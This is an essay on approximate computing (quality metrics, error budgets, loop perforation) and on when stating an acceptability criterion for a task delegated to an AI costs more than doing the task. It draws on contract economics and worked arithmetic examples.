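# When Specifying Acceptable Approximation Costs More Than Doing the Task

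## Approximate computing and the question of what is good enough

Lossy image compression shrinks a photograph's file by discarding part of the picture. JPEG is the familiar example, and *Information Technology* (1992), a recommendation from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, sets out the procedure. The encoder cuts the picture into blocks of eight by eight samples and turns each block into 64 coefficients, numbers that record how much of each of 64 fixed patterns the block contains. It then divides each coefficient by a step size from a table of 64 values and rounds to the nearest whole number, which loses detail. With a step size of 16, a coefficient of 37 becomes 2, and the program that opens the file multiplies back and gets 32. With a step size of 8, the same coefficient becomes 5 and comes back as 40, which is closer to 37, but the file is usually larger.

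One photograph can have many JPEG versions, depending on the quantization table used to compress it. The standard specifies the arithmetic in detail but has no default table. Applications choose values to suit "their particular image characteristics, display devices, and viewing conditions", so whoever uses the format decides how good the picture has to be. An annex prints two sample tables, based on experiments with what viewers notice, but warns that they are "not necessarily suitable for any particular application". It adds that halving the values usually gives a picture nearly indistinguishable from the original. The committee meant the format to serve both desktop publishing and medical imaging, and it is hard to see how one table could have suited both.

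### What approximate computing is and why it arose

JPEG is an early example of approximate computing, the much wider practice of designing programs or hardware to return slightly wrong results in exchange for less time or energy. The idea is older than the name. *A Taxonomy of General Purpose Approximate Computing Techniques* (Moreau, San Miguel and colleagues) notes that floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store most fractions, only approximate the real numbers. *Approximate Computing Survey, Part I* (Leon, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) traces approximate arithmetic back to the 1960s but dates the first systematic attempts to define a field to the late 2000s.

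The timing of interest in approximate computing has to do with chips. For decades, engineers who made transistors smaller could also lower their voltage, so a chip could hold more of them without running hotter. This regularity, known as Dennard's law, ended in the mid-2000s. Transistors kept shrinking, but the voltage did not fall to match, so each square millimetre drew more power. Power became a limit both for phones, with their small batteries, and for data centres, with their large electricity and cooling bills. Ben Khadra (2017), in *An introduction to approximate computing*, adds a second pressure, reliability. Very small transistors suffer more faults and vary more from one to the next, so manufacturers have to leave wider safety margins. If software could tolerate an occasional fault, manufacturers could narrow those margins and save power.

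Engineers had always made trade-offs between quality and resource use by hand, and Ben Khadra regards that as ordinary engineering. The goal of the newer research is to automate this with a tool that takes a working program and derives one that uses fewer resources but still gives acceptable results.

Approximate computing is only useful if the program can tolerate some error, and many programs can. Leon and colleagues list seven reasons why. Some concern the data. A microphone or motion sensor delivers noise along with the signal, and in *Exploiting Errors for Efficiency*, Stanley-Marbell, Alaghi and colleagues (2018) even claim that exact computation on physical signals is impossible, because every measurement already carries some uncertainty. Other reasons concern the problem. A machine-learning task may have several equally good answers, and in data mining there may be no perfect answer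 to compare with. Some algorithms are approximate by design or correct their own errors. The remaining reasons concern people, since viewers do not notice a few missing pixels and users sometimes accept lower quality.

That last group matters most here. An engineer can find noise and self-correction by studying the program and its data, but the code doesn't show what a viewer notices or what a user will tolerate.

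### Loop perforation, and who supplies the criterion

Programs spend much of their time in loops, which repeat the same instructions over many items. A technique called loop perforation skips some of the repetitions. For example, a program that averages a million readings might read only every second one. This changes the answer, but often only slightly, because the skipped items mostly resemble the ones that remain.

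In *Managing Performance vs. Accuracy Trade-offs With Loop Perforation*, Sidiroglou, Misailovic and colleagues present a tool they built to perforate loops automatically. It takes the most time-consuming loops in a program, perforates each at several rates, and runs the altered program on representative inputs. It rejects any change that crashes the program, corrupts memory, fails to save time or pushes the error past a set limit, then searches for combinations of the remaining changes. The savings were significant on five of seven benchmark programs, and the best ran about seven times as fast while their outputs differed from the originals by less than 10%. Sidiroglou and colleagues do not claim that the method works everywhere. Compilers and databases mostly have to be exactly right, which leaves little room for approximation.

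The tool finds the loops, picks the rates and takes the measurements, but it cannot determine that 10% is tolerable. In *Quality of Service Profiling* (Misailovic, Sidiroglou and colleagues, 2010), an earlier paper from the same group, the developer has to supply a procedure that compares the altered program's output with the original's and returns a number, as well as a bound on that number, and everything the tool does afterwards depends on both.

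Later researchers tried to reduce the programmer's work further. Venkatagiri, Mahmoud and Adve, in *Towards More Precision in Approximate Computing*, consider it unreasonable to ask a programmer which individual instructions can tolerate an error, so they built a tool to find out. But they still require the programmer to provide at least an error measure for the final output and an acceptable limit on it. Ben Khadra sees one way to avoid this requirement. A tool made for a single domain, such as image compression, can come with that domain's usual measure built in, so its users need not specify anything. However, the tool then doesn't work for other domains, and somebody still had to choose the measure.

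### The terms, worked through on a step counter

Stanley-Marbell and colleagues ran a step-counting program on data from a motion sensor, and it counted 19 steps. When they replaced 5% of the sensor samples with zeros, to imitate a sensor that occasionally fails, the program counted 16.

The 19 is the *reference output*: the result of the exact computation, against which one compares an approximate result. (Leon and colleagues call it the golden result.) A *quality metric* is a procedure that scores how far a result falls short, usually by such a comparison. Misailovic and colleagues use the relative difference, averaged over all the numbers in the output:

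d = (1/m) × Σ |(oᵢ − ôᵢ) / oᵢ|

Here m is the number of values in the output, oᵢ is a value from the original program, and ôᵢ is the matching value from the altered one. A d of zero would mean the two outputs are the same. The step counter outputs one value, so d = 3/19, or about 0.16.

The *quality threshold* is the worst acceptable score. The count of 16 passes at a threshold of 0.20 but fails at 0.10. Stanley-Marbell and colleagues describe 16 as relatively close to the noise-free count, and remark that small errors in a step count often do not matter to anyone. Venkatagiri and colleagues complain that researchers often apply a limit of around 10% indiscriminately, and that limit would reject this result. Whether 16 is acceptable depends on how the count will be used. It is probably fine for someone curious about a day's walking, but may well not be for a trial that pays people by the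 step.

An *error budget* is the total permitted error when several parts of a program have to share it. Suppose the limit is 20%, which is 3.8 steps on a count of 19. The faulty sensor has already missed three, which leaves 0.8 of a step for a designer who also wants to perforate the loop that smooths the data. One more missed step would bring the count to 15 and the error to 21%, over the limit. Real errors can also cancel or amplify one another, so dividing a budget takes more than subtraction. Some writers use the phrase more loosely, for the allowance as a whole. *Approximate Computing Survey, Part II* (2023) reports a data-mining case in which loop perforation gave a 6.4-fold speedup on an error budget of 5% and a 7.1-fold speedup on 10%. Doubling the permitted error made the program only a little faster, so it can be worth asking whether the looser limit was needed.

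The *acceptability criterion* is whatever separates the results a person would accept for a given use from those they would reject, whether or not anyone has written it down. A metric with its threshold is an attempt to write the criterion down, and may not capture it accurately. The field uses a narrower notion of acceptability. Leon and colleagues define an acceptable result as one that satisfies the application's accuracy constraints and error bounds, which assumes that someone has stated the constraints correctly.

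A well-known failure in office scanners shows how wrong an approximation can be. In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, Kriesel describes scanning a construction plan on a Xerox machine in July 2013 and printing it. The copy looked right, but it gave one room an area of about 22 square metres and a much larger room next door 14. In a scanned cost table, a 65 had become an 85. When the machine matched patches of the page as identical, it saved space by storing one and reusing it, so a crisp 8 could replace a 6. Xerox (2013) told customers that such substitutions were unlikely at the factory settings, which gave files "appropriate for viewing or printing".

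That description was fair enough for how the page looked. A metric that averaged the difference between pixels would also barely have changed when a digit was swapped. But the scan was worthless to anyone who meant to build from the plan or pay from the table. The case is limited as evidence about tolerances, since the main cause turned out to be an eight-year-old software bug and nobody had decided that wrong digits were acceptable. However, Kriesel reports that Xerox already knew about the substitutions in one compression mode and had mentioned them in a 300-page manual.

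### From programs to AI

Engineers already apply approximate computing to AI models by storing their parameters with fewer digits. This saves memory and energy but adds some error, so they need a threshold for how much error is acceptable. *Modest, artistic, and radical solutions to the environmental impact* (2026) cites one group that insists a low-precision model be no more than 5% less accurate than the full-precision one. This report concerns the person who uses the model rather than the model itself.

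Someone who asks an AI for a report, a design or a change to a program is in a similar position to the developer with the perforation tool. Many different results would be acceptable, since a report could make its points in another order and a code change could use either of two libraries. Some results would be unacceptable, such as a report that misreads its main source, a bracket that no workshop could machine, or a code change that passes the tests but makes the next change harder. The AI does the work, but the criterion for what is acceptable has to come from the person or some other source.

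The link between the two fields is an analogy. Researchers in approximate computing measured programs, and their results alone are not evidence about people who delegate a report. The following sections test where the analogy holds, but it is already weak in at least two places. First, a developer can run the original program and compare outputs, whereas a person who already had the reference report would not need to ask for one. Approximate computing sometimes has this problem too, and Leon and colleagues list the lack of a golden result, a correct output to compare against, among the reasons some programs tolerate error. Second, the errors of a perforated loop come from a shortcut that somebody chose and whose rate they set, whereas nobody chooses where an AI's report will fall short.

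The need for a criterion does carry over to delegation, which can fail for lack of one under three conditions. The criterion may be tacit, so the person can tell a good result from a bad one on sight but has not put the difference into words, and perhaps cannot. It may depend on the use, so a criterion stated for one reader or purpose accepts the wrong results for another. Or it may take more effort to state than the task takes to do, in which case a person who could do the task might as well have done it.

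## When stating the criterion costs more than doing the task

A developer may spend a day choosing the error measure and limit for a perforated program, but that work can serve thousands of runs. Someone who asks an AI for a single report will use the criterion only once. Whether stating it is worth the effort depends on a few quantities, which a person can compare with simple arithmetic.

### The cost rule

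It helps to count everything in minutes of the person's time. The *stating cost*, S, is the effort of working out the criterion and expressing it for someone or something else. If one statement serves N uses, each use bears S/N. The *checking cost*, C, is the effort of deciding whether a returned result is acceptable, and the *doing cost*, D, is the effort of producing an acceptable result oneself. R covers running the machine and waiting for it. With probability p the result passes the check, and otherwise the person does the task after all. With probability q a bad result slips through and causes a loss L. Delegation pays when

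S/N + R + C + (1 − p)D + qL < D

This is arithmetic rather than a finding from the literature, and a made-up example illustrates it. Suppose a task takes an hour to do, 40 minutes to explain and 10 minutes to check, and seven results in ten pass. Leaving out R and qL for now, delegating the task once takes 40 + 10 + 0.3 × 60 = 68 minutes, which is longer than doing it oneself. If the same explanation serves five uses, each takes 8 + 10 + 18 = 36 minutes, and delegation saves 24 minutes per use.

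Rearranging the inequality gives the break-even point:

S/N < pD − C

The right-hand side is the average time that delegation saves on doing the task, minus the time spent checking. In the example it is 42 − 10 = 32 minutes, so two uses save more than the 40 minutes spent on the explanation. But if C is larger than pD, more uses won't help, because the person loses time on each one even if stating the criterion takes no time. In the example, this happens when fewer than one result in six passes.

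Undetected errors add further time. If one use in 50 lets through a mistake that takes ten hours to fix, qL adds an average of 12 minutes per use. The five-use figure rises from 36 to 48 minutes, and two uses now only break even. Sharing the statement does not reduce this added time and may even increase it, since an omission in a shared statement can let the same bad result through every time.

The conclusion about a single use is less firm than the gap between 68 and 60 minutes suggests. Part of the 40 minutes is spent deciding what the result should be, which a person doing the task alone would also have to do. If that part takes 15 minutes, someone who takes over after a failure needs only 45 more minutes, and the expected time drops to 63.5 minutes. The person can also send a failed result back. Suppose a correction takes 5 minutes to write, which counts toward S, and the next attempt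 again has a 70% chance of passing. A retry then takes 5 + 10 + 18 = 33 minutes on average, compared with 60 for doing the task. Even without the 15-minute saving, this brings a single use down to 59.9 minutes. That is probably optimistic, because a result that failed over something the person never mentioned will usually fail again until a correction mentions it.

Repairing the failed result by hand may be the worst choice. Berry, in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*, hypothesises that correcting a language model's code takes people significantly more effort than correcting their own, because they have to study unfamiliar code without knowing where the defects are, or whether there are any. Berry starts from older data on human projects, where correcting a requirements error during programming typically took ten times the effort of getting the code right from the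 start. At that ratio, if a quarter of the generated code is wrong, correcting it would take 2.5 times the effort of writing the whole program.

I would not rely on that number, because it applies figures for requirements errors to all errors, and only people made the repairs in the old projects. A person can also limit the damage by throwing the code away, which Berry recommends for buggy code and which is the assumption behind the term (1 − p)D. When a machine does the rewriting, starting over takes little more than R and another check.

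Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, make a similar comparison for systems in which AI agents pass work to people and to one another. They group the effort of negotiation, contract writing, verification and the delegator's own reasoning as "delegation overhead". They argue that short, predictable, low-stakes tasks fall below a "complexity floor" and are better done directly. They propose the floor as part of a design and do not measure it. It seems right for one-off tasks, since even a trivial request takes some time to write and check. However, someone who spends an hour explaining a two-minute task that comes up every working day can recover that time within months if the results need almost no checking, but may never recover the time spent explaining a week's work that happens once.

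### Stating only part of the criterion

So far S has been fixed, as if a person had to state the criterion completely or not at all. In practice people stop after a sentence or a page, and the chance of an acceptable result depends on how much of the criterion they have stated. Let s be the number of minutes they spend stating it, and p(s) the resulting chance of passing. The table keeps the one-hour task and the ten-minute check, and assumes that the early minutes of explanation help most.

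| Minutes spent stating | Chance of passing | Cost per use, one use | Cost per use, five uses | Cost per use, twenty uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 5 | 45% | 48 | 44 | 43 |
| 15 | 60% | 49 | 37 | 35 |
| 40 | 70% | 68 | 36 | 30 |
| 90 | 85% | 109 | 37 | 24 |

The fullest statement takes an hour and a half, which is longer than the task, so writing it for a single use would be absurd. But a five-minute explanation brings the total for delegating down to 48 minutes, so delegation is still worthwhile. Delegation doesn't necessarily fail, then, when a full specification takes longer than the task. It fails only if every level of statement fails, that is, if p(s)D − s/N is no greater than C + R + qL for every s.

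The more times a criterion will be used, the more time it is worth spending to state it. Another minute is worthwhile as long as it raises p by more than 1/(ND). For a one-hour task, that threshold is about 1.7 percentage points with one use and a third of a point with five. This is why the best stopping point in the table moves from 5 minutes with one use to 40 with five and 90 with twenty.

If the top and bottom rows stay the same but the chance of passing is only 15% after 5 minutes, 20% after 15 and 30% after 40, a single use takes 66, 73 and 92 minutes at those points, and no option is faster than doing the work. The full specification takes as long as before, but the first few minutes spent on it help less. "One page, decisions at the top" gets a person most of the way to a usable meeting summary, because a summary follows conventions that nobody has to explain. But the stories worth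 telling in a speech for a friend's wedding are in the speaker's head. By the time the speaker has typed out enough of them and noted which ones the grandparents shouldn't hear, most of the speech is written.

An essay on coding agents from the technology publisher O'Reilly also puts the least total effort somewhere between no specification and a complete one. For a small, well-bounded task, it recommends a goal, a few examples, a list of things not to attempt and clear acceptance criteria. It recommends more detail for routine work, such as moving data between systems, because that work is easy to constrain and test. For exploratory work, it recommends less detail, with set boundaries and an open outcome. The essay is one practitioner's opinion and has no measurements of where the minimum lies, but the pattern would fit if the first minutes spent stating the criterion help more in some kinds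 of work than in others.

The essay also describes how these quantities interact. An acceptance test takes effort to write but then checks the same condition on every run, so time added to S reduces C. Tomašev and colleagues' framework involves the same exchange. The delegator splits a task until someone or something can verify each part precisely, and every new part needs its own statement. Each statement also needs review, which counts toward S, because it can contradict itself or be precise about the wrong thing. More specification doesn't always help either, since p doesn't always rise with s. According to the essay, current models become less reliable as their input grows, and old plans left among the instructions can give a model conflicting directions. Someone who reuses a statement for months has to spend time pruning it, so S is not quite a one-time effort.

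### Contracts that cost money to write

Even very large commercial contracts contain vague phrases such as "best efforts" and "reasonable care". *Will AI Agents Make the Perfect Contract*, from the Washington think tank AEI, describes how Corrao, Flynn and Sastry explain this vagueness as a balance between the front-end costs of drafting and the back-end costs that arise later. Economists have worked on this trade-off for decades, and their models define more carefully than the table above what a person is paying for.

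*Costly Contract Contingencies* (Dye, 1985) presents an early model in which consumers and producers can make a contract depend on later events but have to pay for the contingencies they include. These costs affect which contracts they choose, and they may leave out a foreseeable event because adding a clause for it would cost more than it is worth.

*Rigidity, Discretion, and the Costs of Writing Contracts* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2002) starts from the cost of describing both the circumstances and the behaviour one wants, and distinguishes two ways a contract can fall short. A contract has *discretion* if it doesn't describe the required behaviour in enough detail, and *rigidity* if the obligations don't vary enough with circumstances. An instruction to an AI can fall short in the same ways. "Write something about sales" leaves too much open, while "always use three charts" is clear but wrong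 for a weekly report that sometimes needs only one.

In an earlier paper, *Contracting over Time when Writing is Costly*, Battigalli and Maggi (2000) suppose that contracts consist of simple sentences, each of which costs c to write. In their example, an airport guard should search a bag if and only if the bag is red. That clause costs 2c because it describes an event and an action. "Search the bag" costs c, and omitting the instruction costs nothing. They assume that both parties and the courts understand every sentence identically, that courts can verify what happened, and that the guard always prefers the opposite of what the employer wants, so the guard does the wrong thing whenever the contract leaves a task open.

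A one-period version of the model, with the contract written before anyone sees the bag, shows how the gaps arise. Suppose a sentence costs 5 and 80% of bags are red. If getting the task right is worth 100, the conditional clause yields 100 − 10 = 90 and the blunt clause yields 80 − 5 = 75, so the employer writes the conditional clause. If it is worth only 20, the conditional clause yields 10 and the blunt clause 11, so the employer writes the blunt clause and accepts some rigidity. If it is worth 5, both clauses lose money, so the employer writes neither and leaves the guard without instructions.

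These results depend heavily on the guard's contrariness. An AI that gets no instruction on some point will often choose well. If its default is right 70% of the time, saying nothing about the task worth 20 yields 14, which is more than either clause yields. For the task worth 100, the conditional clause adds only 20 to what saying nothing would yield, whereas it added 90 for the guard. Better defaults make fewer clauses worth writing. In this respect, instructing an AI differs greatly from drafting a contract with someone whose interests oppose one's own, so contract models will tend to overestimate how much a person has to state.

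The 2000 paper is mainly about repeated dealings, and it refines the idea of sharing S over N uses. Each period the parties see the circumstances and can modify the previous contract. They can write "search if and only if red" once, for 2c. Or they can write "search" for c and pay another c for an exception whenever a bag is some other colour. Let u be the chance of the usual case, and d the weight the parties give to each next period relative to the present one. If the first bag is red, the total cost of working by exceptions is

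c(1 − du)/(1 − d)

and the conditional clause is cheaper when d > 1/(2 − u). This amounts to expecting more than one exception over the life of the relationship, with later exceptions counting for less.

For example, someone who gets a weekly sales summary from an AI may want a warning whenever the figures are provisional. If that happens about one week in ten, and describing when to warn takes as long as asking for the warning, a standing instruction saves time only if the summaries will continue for more than about ten further weeks. N for each clause is therefore the number of times the clause will make a difference, which can be far smaller than the number of times the task recurs. Dividing the time spent writing a long set of instructions by the number of times the task recurs can make the instructions seem more worthwhile than they are.

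*Costly contracting in a long-term relationship* (Battigalli and Maggi, 2008) treats the cost of describing circumstances separately from the cost of describing behaviour. When the cost of describing circumstances is low, the parties write a conditional clause at the outset. When it is high, they give fresh instructions as needed. At intermediate costs, it can be best to begin with an unconditional clause and replace it with a conditional one later. The paper cites a study of natural gas supply in the United States, where many contracts gained conditional clauses over time. A user who adds a standing rule only after making the same correction a few times is doing something similar, which on this account can be sensible.

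### How complete a design to buy

Construction gives a more concrete version of the problem, with some data. In *Incentives versus Transaction Costs* (2001), Bajari and Tadelis model a buyer who has to pay for a design before anyone builds it, and who can choose how complete to make it. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis (2003), in *Auctions Versus Negotiations in Procurement*, give the model in compact form. Let τ be the share of the instructions that the buyer actually writes, which is also the probability that the plans cover whatever comes up. The buyer chooses τ and a type of contract to maximise

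τv + (1 − τ)v′ − c − d(τ, T)

Here v is the value of the building if the plans suffice, v′ is its value if they need changing, c is the cost of construction, and d is the cost of the design. Design costs rise with the completeness of the plans, τ, and the complexity of the project, T, and adding completeness costs more when the project is complex. Under a fixed-price contract, the builder has an incentive to keep c low but haggles over every change, so v′ is low. Under a cost-plus contract, the buyer reimburses the builder's costs and pays a fee, so construction costs more but changes are easy.

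Suppose v is 100. Let v′ be 40 and c 30 under a fixed price, against 80 and 40 under cost-plus, and let the design cost Tτ²/2. For a simple project with T = 40, the buyer does best with a complete design at a fixed price, which is worth 50, while the best cost-plus arrangement is worth 45. For a complex project with T = 100, the buyer does best to write only a fifth of the instructions and sign a cost-plus contract. That is worth 42, and the best fixed-price arrangement only 28. (The figures are invented, but the direction is Bajari and Tadelis's result.)

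Planning ahead is less valuable when delegated work is easy to change. Asking an AI for another version is closer to a cost-plus contract than a fixed-price one, since nobody has to renegotiate a fee, and this favours a short request followed by corrections. Correcting later doesn't help if the flaw is found only after someone has acted on the result.

Buyers seem to behave roughly as the model predicts. Bajari, McMillan and Tadelis studied private non-residential building projects in Northern California between 1995 and 2000. Buyers negotiated directly with a builder for 44% of the projects and used open competitive bidding for 18%, and they were more likely to negotiate when the project was more complex. Negotiated contracts are mostly cost-plus, according to the industry sources they consulted. However, their data didn't include the form of the contract or how the project turned out, so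 they couldn't test whether buyers chose well.

Gaps in a design cost money. Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis, in *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, estimate that adapting highway paving contracts to changes costs on average about ten percent of the winning bid. A buyer could avoid some of that cost with better plans, but would have to pay for them.

The closest parallel to giving up on delegation is a firm's choice between making a product and buying it. *Incentive versus Transaction Costs* (2000), an earlier version of Bajari and Tadelis's paper, concludes that firms should make the more complex products themselves. A firm that does this still delegates, but to employees whom a manager can redirect from day to day. So the result may be less a reason to do a task alone when the criterion takes too much work to state than a reason to keep the worker close enough to correct, which a person can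 do fairly well with an AI in a chat window.

### The cost of working out what one wants

Most of these models include a cost of writing and assume that the parties already know what they want. *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (2018), by the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, adds a cost for the earlier step of working out payoffs, meaning how good or bad each action would be in each situation. The paper calls this step *judgment*. In its model, a person chooses between a safe action, which pays the same whatever happens, and a risky one, whose payoff depends on the situation. The person has to think about each possible situation separately to learn the risky action's payoff there. Better prediction makes this thinking more valuable, as long as the thinking isn't too difficult, because knowing the situation is of little use to people who don't know what they want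 in it.

S can be large even when the final statement is short, because the person has to decide in advance what is acceptable in each situation that might arise. If there are 30 such situations and each takes two minutes of thought, the person spends an hour before writing anything. Someone who does the task by hand thinks only about the situations that come up, perhaps three or four.

One way to save effort on a judgment is to postpone it. In *Satisficing Contracts*, Bolton and Faure-Grimaud study parties for whom deliberation takes time. These parties may leave a future transaction open and agree only on who will decide it, so that person can think about it later. Someone making a request to an AI can do the same with a short instruction such as "Ask me before you change the layout." They don't have to work out in advance which layout changes they would accept, but they do have to be available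 when the question comes.

Cost may not be the only reason to leave things out. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (2013), a post on Organizations and Markets, summarises an argument by Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart that parties leave gaps deliberately because explicit clauses can make later renegotiation harder. This argument seems to apply poorly to AI requests. It assumes two parties who each have something to defend when they reopen the deal, but a person revising a request to an AI mostly has only their own interests to consider.

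### How long does the statement have to be?

The contract models also differ in how the cost of a statement grows. Battigalli and Maggi compare their own approach with one closer to Dye's, in which every possible circumstance needs its own description. If ten yes-or-no facts about a passenger each call for their own action, ten conditional clauses cover everything for 20c. But the ten facts can combine in 1,024 ways, and a contract that lists each combination with the right behaviour costs 2,048c. At that cost, writing everything in advance is hopeless, and the parties should give instructions as they go. A clause like "Search red bags" avoids the need to list combinations because it applies to every passenger with a red bag, whatever else is true of them.

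Counting bits makes this comparison exact, where a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Suppose a task has 16 possible outputs, numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, so naming one takes 4 bits. Suppose also that four of the outputs are acceptable and have nothing in common. There are 1,820 ways to choose four outputs from 16, so naming the acceptable set takes log₂(1820), or about 10.8 bits, more than twice as many as naming an answer. The gap widens quickly as the task grows. With about a million possible outputs (2²⁰), of which a thousand are acceptable, naming one output takes 20 bits and naming an arbitrary acceptable set takes about 11,500.

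A criterion is shorter to state when the acceptable outputs follow a pattern. If the four acceptable outputs are the ones that begin with 00, the criterion only has to specify which two digits matter and what they must be. Only 24 rules have that form, so picking one takes about 4.6 bits, provided that both sides already know the rule's form.

A finished output is itself a sufficient specification, so the person does not need to describe the whole acceptable set. "Return 0010" takes 4 bits plus a fixed instruction to copy, and the result is certain to be acceptable. For one known case, then, the shortest adequate statement is never much longer than the work. The 10.8 bits therefore do not prove that stating a criterion can take far more effort than doing the task.

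Someone who can write out the finished output has already done the task and gains nothing by delegating it. The length of a request or answer is also a poor guide to effort. "Find the two prime factors of this 600-digit number" is a short request for an enormous amount of work, though one multiplication checks the answer. Someone choosing a cover picture from 16 photographs can decide in a minute and answer with a single number, but might struggle for an hour to explain the choice.

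The effort of stating a criterion goes mainly into finding it and covering cases that nobody has seen yet. To illustrate the effort of finding it, suppose it takes a minute to judge whether each of the 16 outputs is acceptable. A person doing the task can stop at the first acceptable one, which takes 3.4 looks on average if they go through the outputs in random order. A person stating the full criterion has to judge all 16, including a dozen or so that they would otherwise never have looked at. Stating the criterion therefore takes about 16 minutes and doing the task about three and a half, regardless of how many bits the statement takes.

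A finished output is not enough to cover unseen cases. Even a good report from last week does not settle what next week's should contain. If a task comes in 100 variants with 16 possible outputs each, a list with one good output per variant takes 400 bits, and compiling it means doing the task 100 times. To do better, the person needs a rule that holds across the variants. Such a rule may not exist, and they can't fully test it against variants they haven't seen. This also complicates the cost rule, because S depends on N. A statement that has to serve many different uses is usually harder to write than a statement for one, so sharing a statement works best when the uses are nearly alike.

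### Saying some of it and leaving the rest open

The mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov described a trade-off in the 1970s that resembles partial specification. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. His *structure function* starts with one object x and asks how tightly one can pin it down with a description of limited length:

h(α) = the smallest value of log₂|A|, over all sets A that contain x and have K(A) ≤ α

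Here |A| is the number of objects in the set. With few bits, one can describe only a large set that includes x. With more bits, one can describe a smaller set, until the description is long enough to single out x and h(α) falls to zero. In the example, an empty description leaves 16 possible outputs and 4 bits still to specify. "Begins with 00" leaves four outputs and 2 bits, and "0010" leaves one output and 0 bits.

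Delegation only requires narrowing the set until most of the remaining outputs are acceptable, not until one is left. Suppose a machine picks at random among the outputs that fit the request. With no request, 4 in 16 are acceptable, so p is 25%. If the acceptable outputs all begin with 00, the hint "begins with 0" leaves 4 good outputs in 8 and doubles p to 50%. Specifying the second digit as well raises p to 100%. But if two of the acceptable outputs begin with 0 and two with 1, the same hint leaves 2 good outputs in 8, and p is still 25%. This is why five minutes of explanation was enough for one task and no amount was enough for the other.

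The comparison has limits. The structure function concerns sets that contain a given object, and any number of sets do. Which of them matches what a person would accept depends on the purpose, which can't be derived mathematically from the object. Nobody can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general either, so it can't be used to measure S. Real AI systems also don't pick at random. A model trained on millions of documents has learned what meeting minutes look like, so a phrase of a few words can replace a description that would otherwise run to pages. The relevant length is therefore the length of what the person has to add to what the model has learned.

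Programmers have a saying that a sufficiently detailed specification is code. The economists Anderlini and Felli (1994) take much the same view of contracts in *Incomplete written contracts*, where they require a formal contract to be an algorithm that takes the state of the world and returns the outcome. If a request has to determine everything a program does, writing the request is programming, and using ordinary English for it saves no work.

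But few requests have to specify every detail. Someone who wants a list sorted can ask for the same items in ascending order. That criterion fully specifies the result, is shorter than any decent sorting program, and leaves the method to whoever does the work. The saying applies to someone who cares about every detail, or who cannot tell in advance which details will matter to them. Even then, existing work can help. O'Reilly's essay recommends deleting most of the design prose once a project has working code and tests, since a coding agent can read the intended behaviour from those. Whoever wrote that code has already done much of the work of specifying the next change.

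## Quality metrics and error budgets in approximate programs

In approximate computing, a tool applies the acceptability criterion to dozens of trial runs without asking anyone, so somebody has to write the criterion as code. Researchers have described how they did this for many programs. These are close to the easiest cases because the outputs are mostly numbers and the exact program is available for comparison, but some of the choices are still awkward.

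### Three decisions behind one score

Researchers often test their methods on Blackscholes, a program that prices stock options, which are rights to buy or sell shares later at a price fixed now. One run prices between 4,096 and 65,536 options. The output is only a list of dollar amounts, but Venkatagiri and colleagues point out that scoring it takes three separate decisions.

One decision is the *error measure* for a single price, which can be absolute, in dollars, or relative, as a percentage of the exact price. A relative measure is fine for some purposes, but an absolute one makes more sense if a trader can tolerate an error of only a few cents. Another decision is the *aggregation*, which turns thousands of separate errors into one score. Venkatagiri and colleagues warn that an average over a large portfolio can hide unacceptable errors in individual prices, and suggest looking at both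 the average and the largest error. The last decision is the *threshold*.

An invented portfolio of five options shows how much depends on these choices.

| Option | Exact price | Approximate price | Absolute error | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0.50 | $0.70 | $0.20 | 40% |
| B | $5.00 | $5.05 | $0.05 | 1% |
| C | $20.00 | $20.20 | $0.20 | 1% |
| D | $40.00 | $40.00 | $0.00 | 0% |
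| E | $100.00 | $101.00 | $1.00 | 1% |

The mean relative error is 8.6%, so the output passes at a threshold of 10%. If the score is the maximum relative error instead, the same output fails because option A is off by 40%. In absolute terms, A is off by only 20 cents, and E has the largest error. The output would fail a limit of 50 cents per option because of E, although E's relative error is just 1%.

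Each of these scores suits some users. A person who owns 10,000 of option A and one of option E would value the A options at $7,000 instead of $5,000, and wouldn't care about the $1 error on E. A person who owns one of each and only wants the total gets $166.95 instead of $165.50, which is less than 1% off. The right score depends on how people will use the prices, which nobody can tell from the prices alone.

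Averages can hide far more in a real run. With 4,096 options, the mean relative error stays below 10% even if 409 prices are off by 100% and the rest are exact. With 65,536 options, 6,553 prices can be that far off. A limit on the maximum error has the opposite problem, since one bad price in 65,536 is enough to fail the whole run. It also works badly with relative errors on tiny prices, because an option worth one cent but priced at two is 100% off. A possible compromise is to limit the share of prices that are wrong by more than a set amount. *Approximate Computing Survey, Part II* includes this among more than a dozen common metrics, but still concludes that each application needs its own set.

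Venkatagiri and colleagues found researchers indiscriminately using an error limit of around 10%, which would allow an error of $2 on a $20 option. Many financial transactions couldn't tolerate that, and for some applications even 3–5% may be too much. But a very tight limit wastes potential savings when an application can tolerate more error. They describe researchers' current choices of limit as largely ad hoc and ask for systematic studies of each domain. They expect audio and video to be harder than option prices, because it's difficult to judge an error there without knowing how people use the output.

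### Which differences count as errors

Somebody also has to decide which differences from the reference output count as errors. The simplest rule is to count them all. In *Green*, Baek and Chilimbi applied this rule to a version of Microsoft's Bing search engine that stopped early instead of processing every matching document. A query counted as a loss if its top results differed from those of the full search, even if only their order changed. Stopping early improved performance by 21% and cut energy use by 14%, while the top results changed for about three queries in a thousand.

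This rule counts swapping the last two results as just as bad as losing the best one, but it takes only a few lines of code and requires no theory of what searchers want. With so few queries changed, a subtler metric would hardly have made a difference. Requiring identical results is probably the easiest criterion to state, but it's useful only when identical results are common. Two competent reports on the same question never match word for word, so this rule would reject every report.

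The metric for canneal, a program that works out the routing of a computer chip, is much more lenient. In *ACCEPT*, Sampson, Baixo and colleagues scored the program's output on routing cost, so a completely different layout with the same routing cost would score just as well. Whoever chose this metric had to know that engineers care about routing cost and not where each wire goes, but the criterion itself was short and allowed any good layout.

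### Dividing the budget by hand

A programmer can divide an error budget among the parts of a program by setting limits on them. The framework that Park, Ni and colleagues present in *Expectation-Oriented Framework for Automating Approximate Programming* lets programmers attach limits to particular values. A limit can apply to how often a value is wrong, how far off it is, or how often it is off by more than a given amount.

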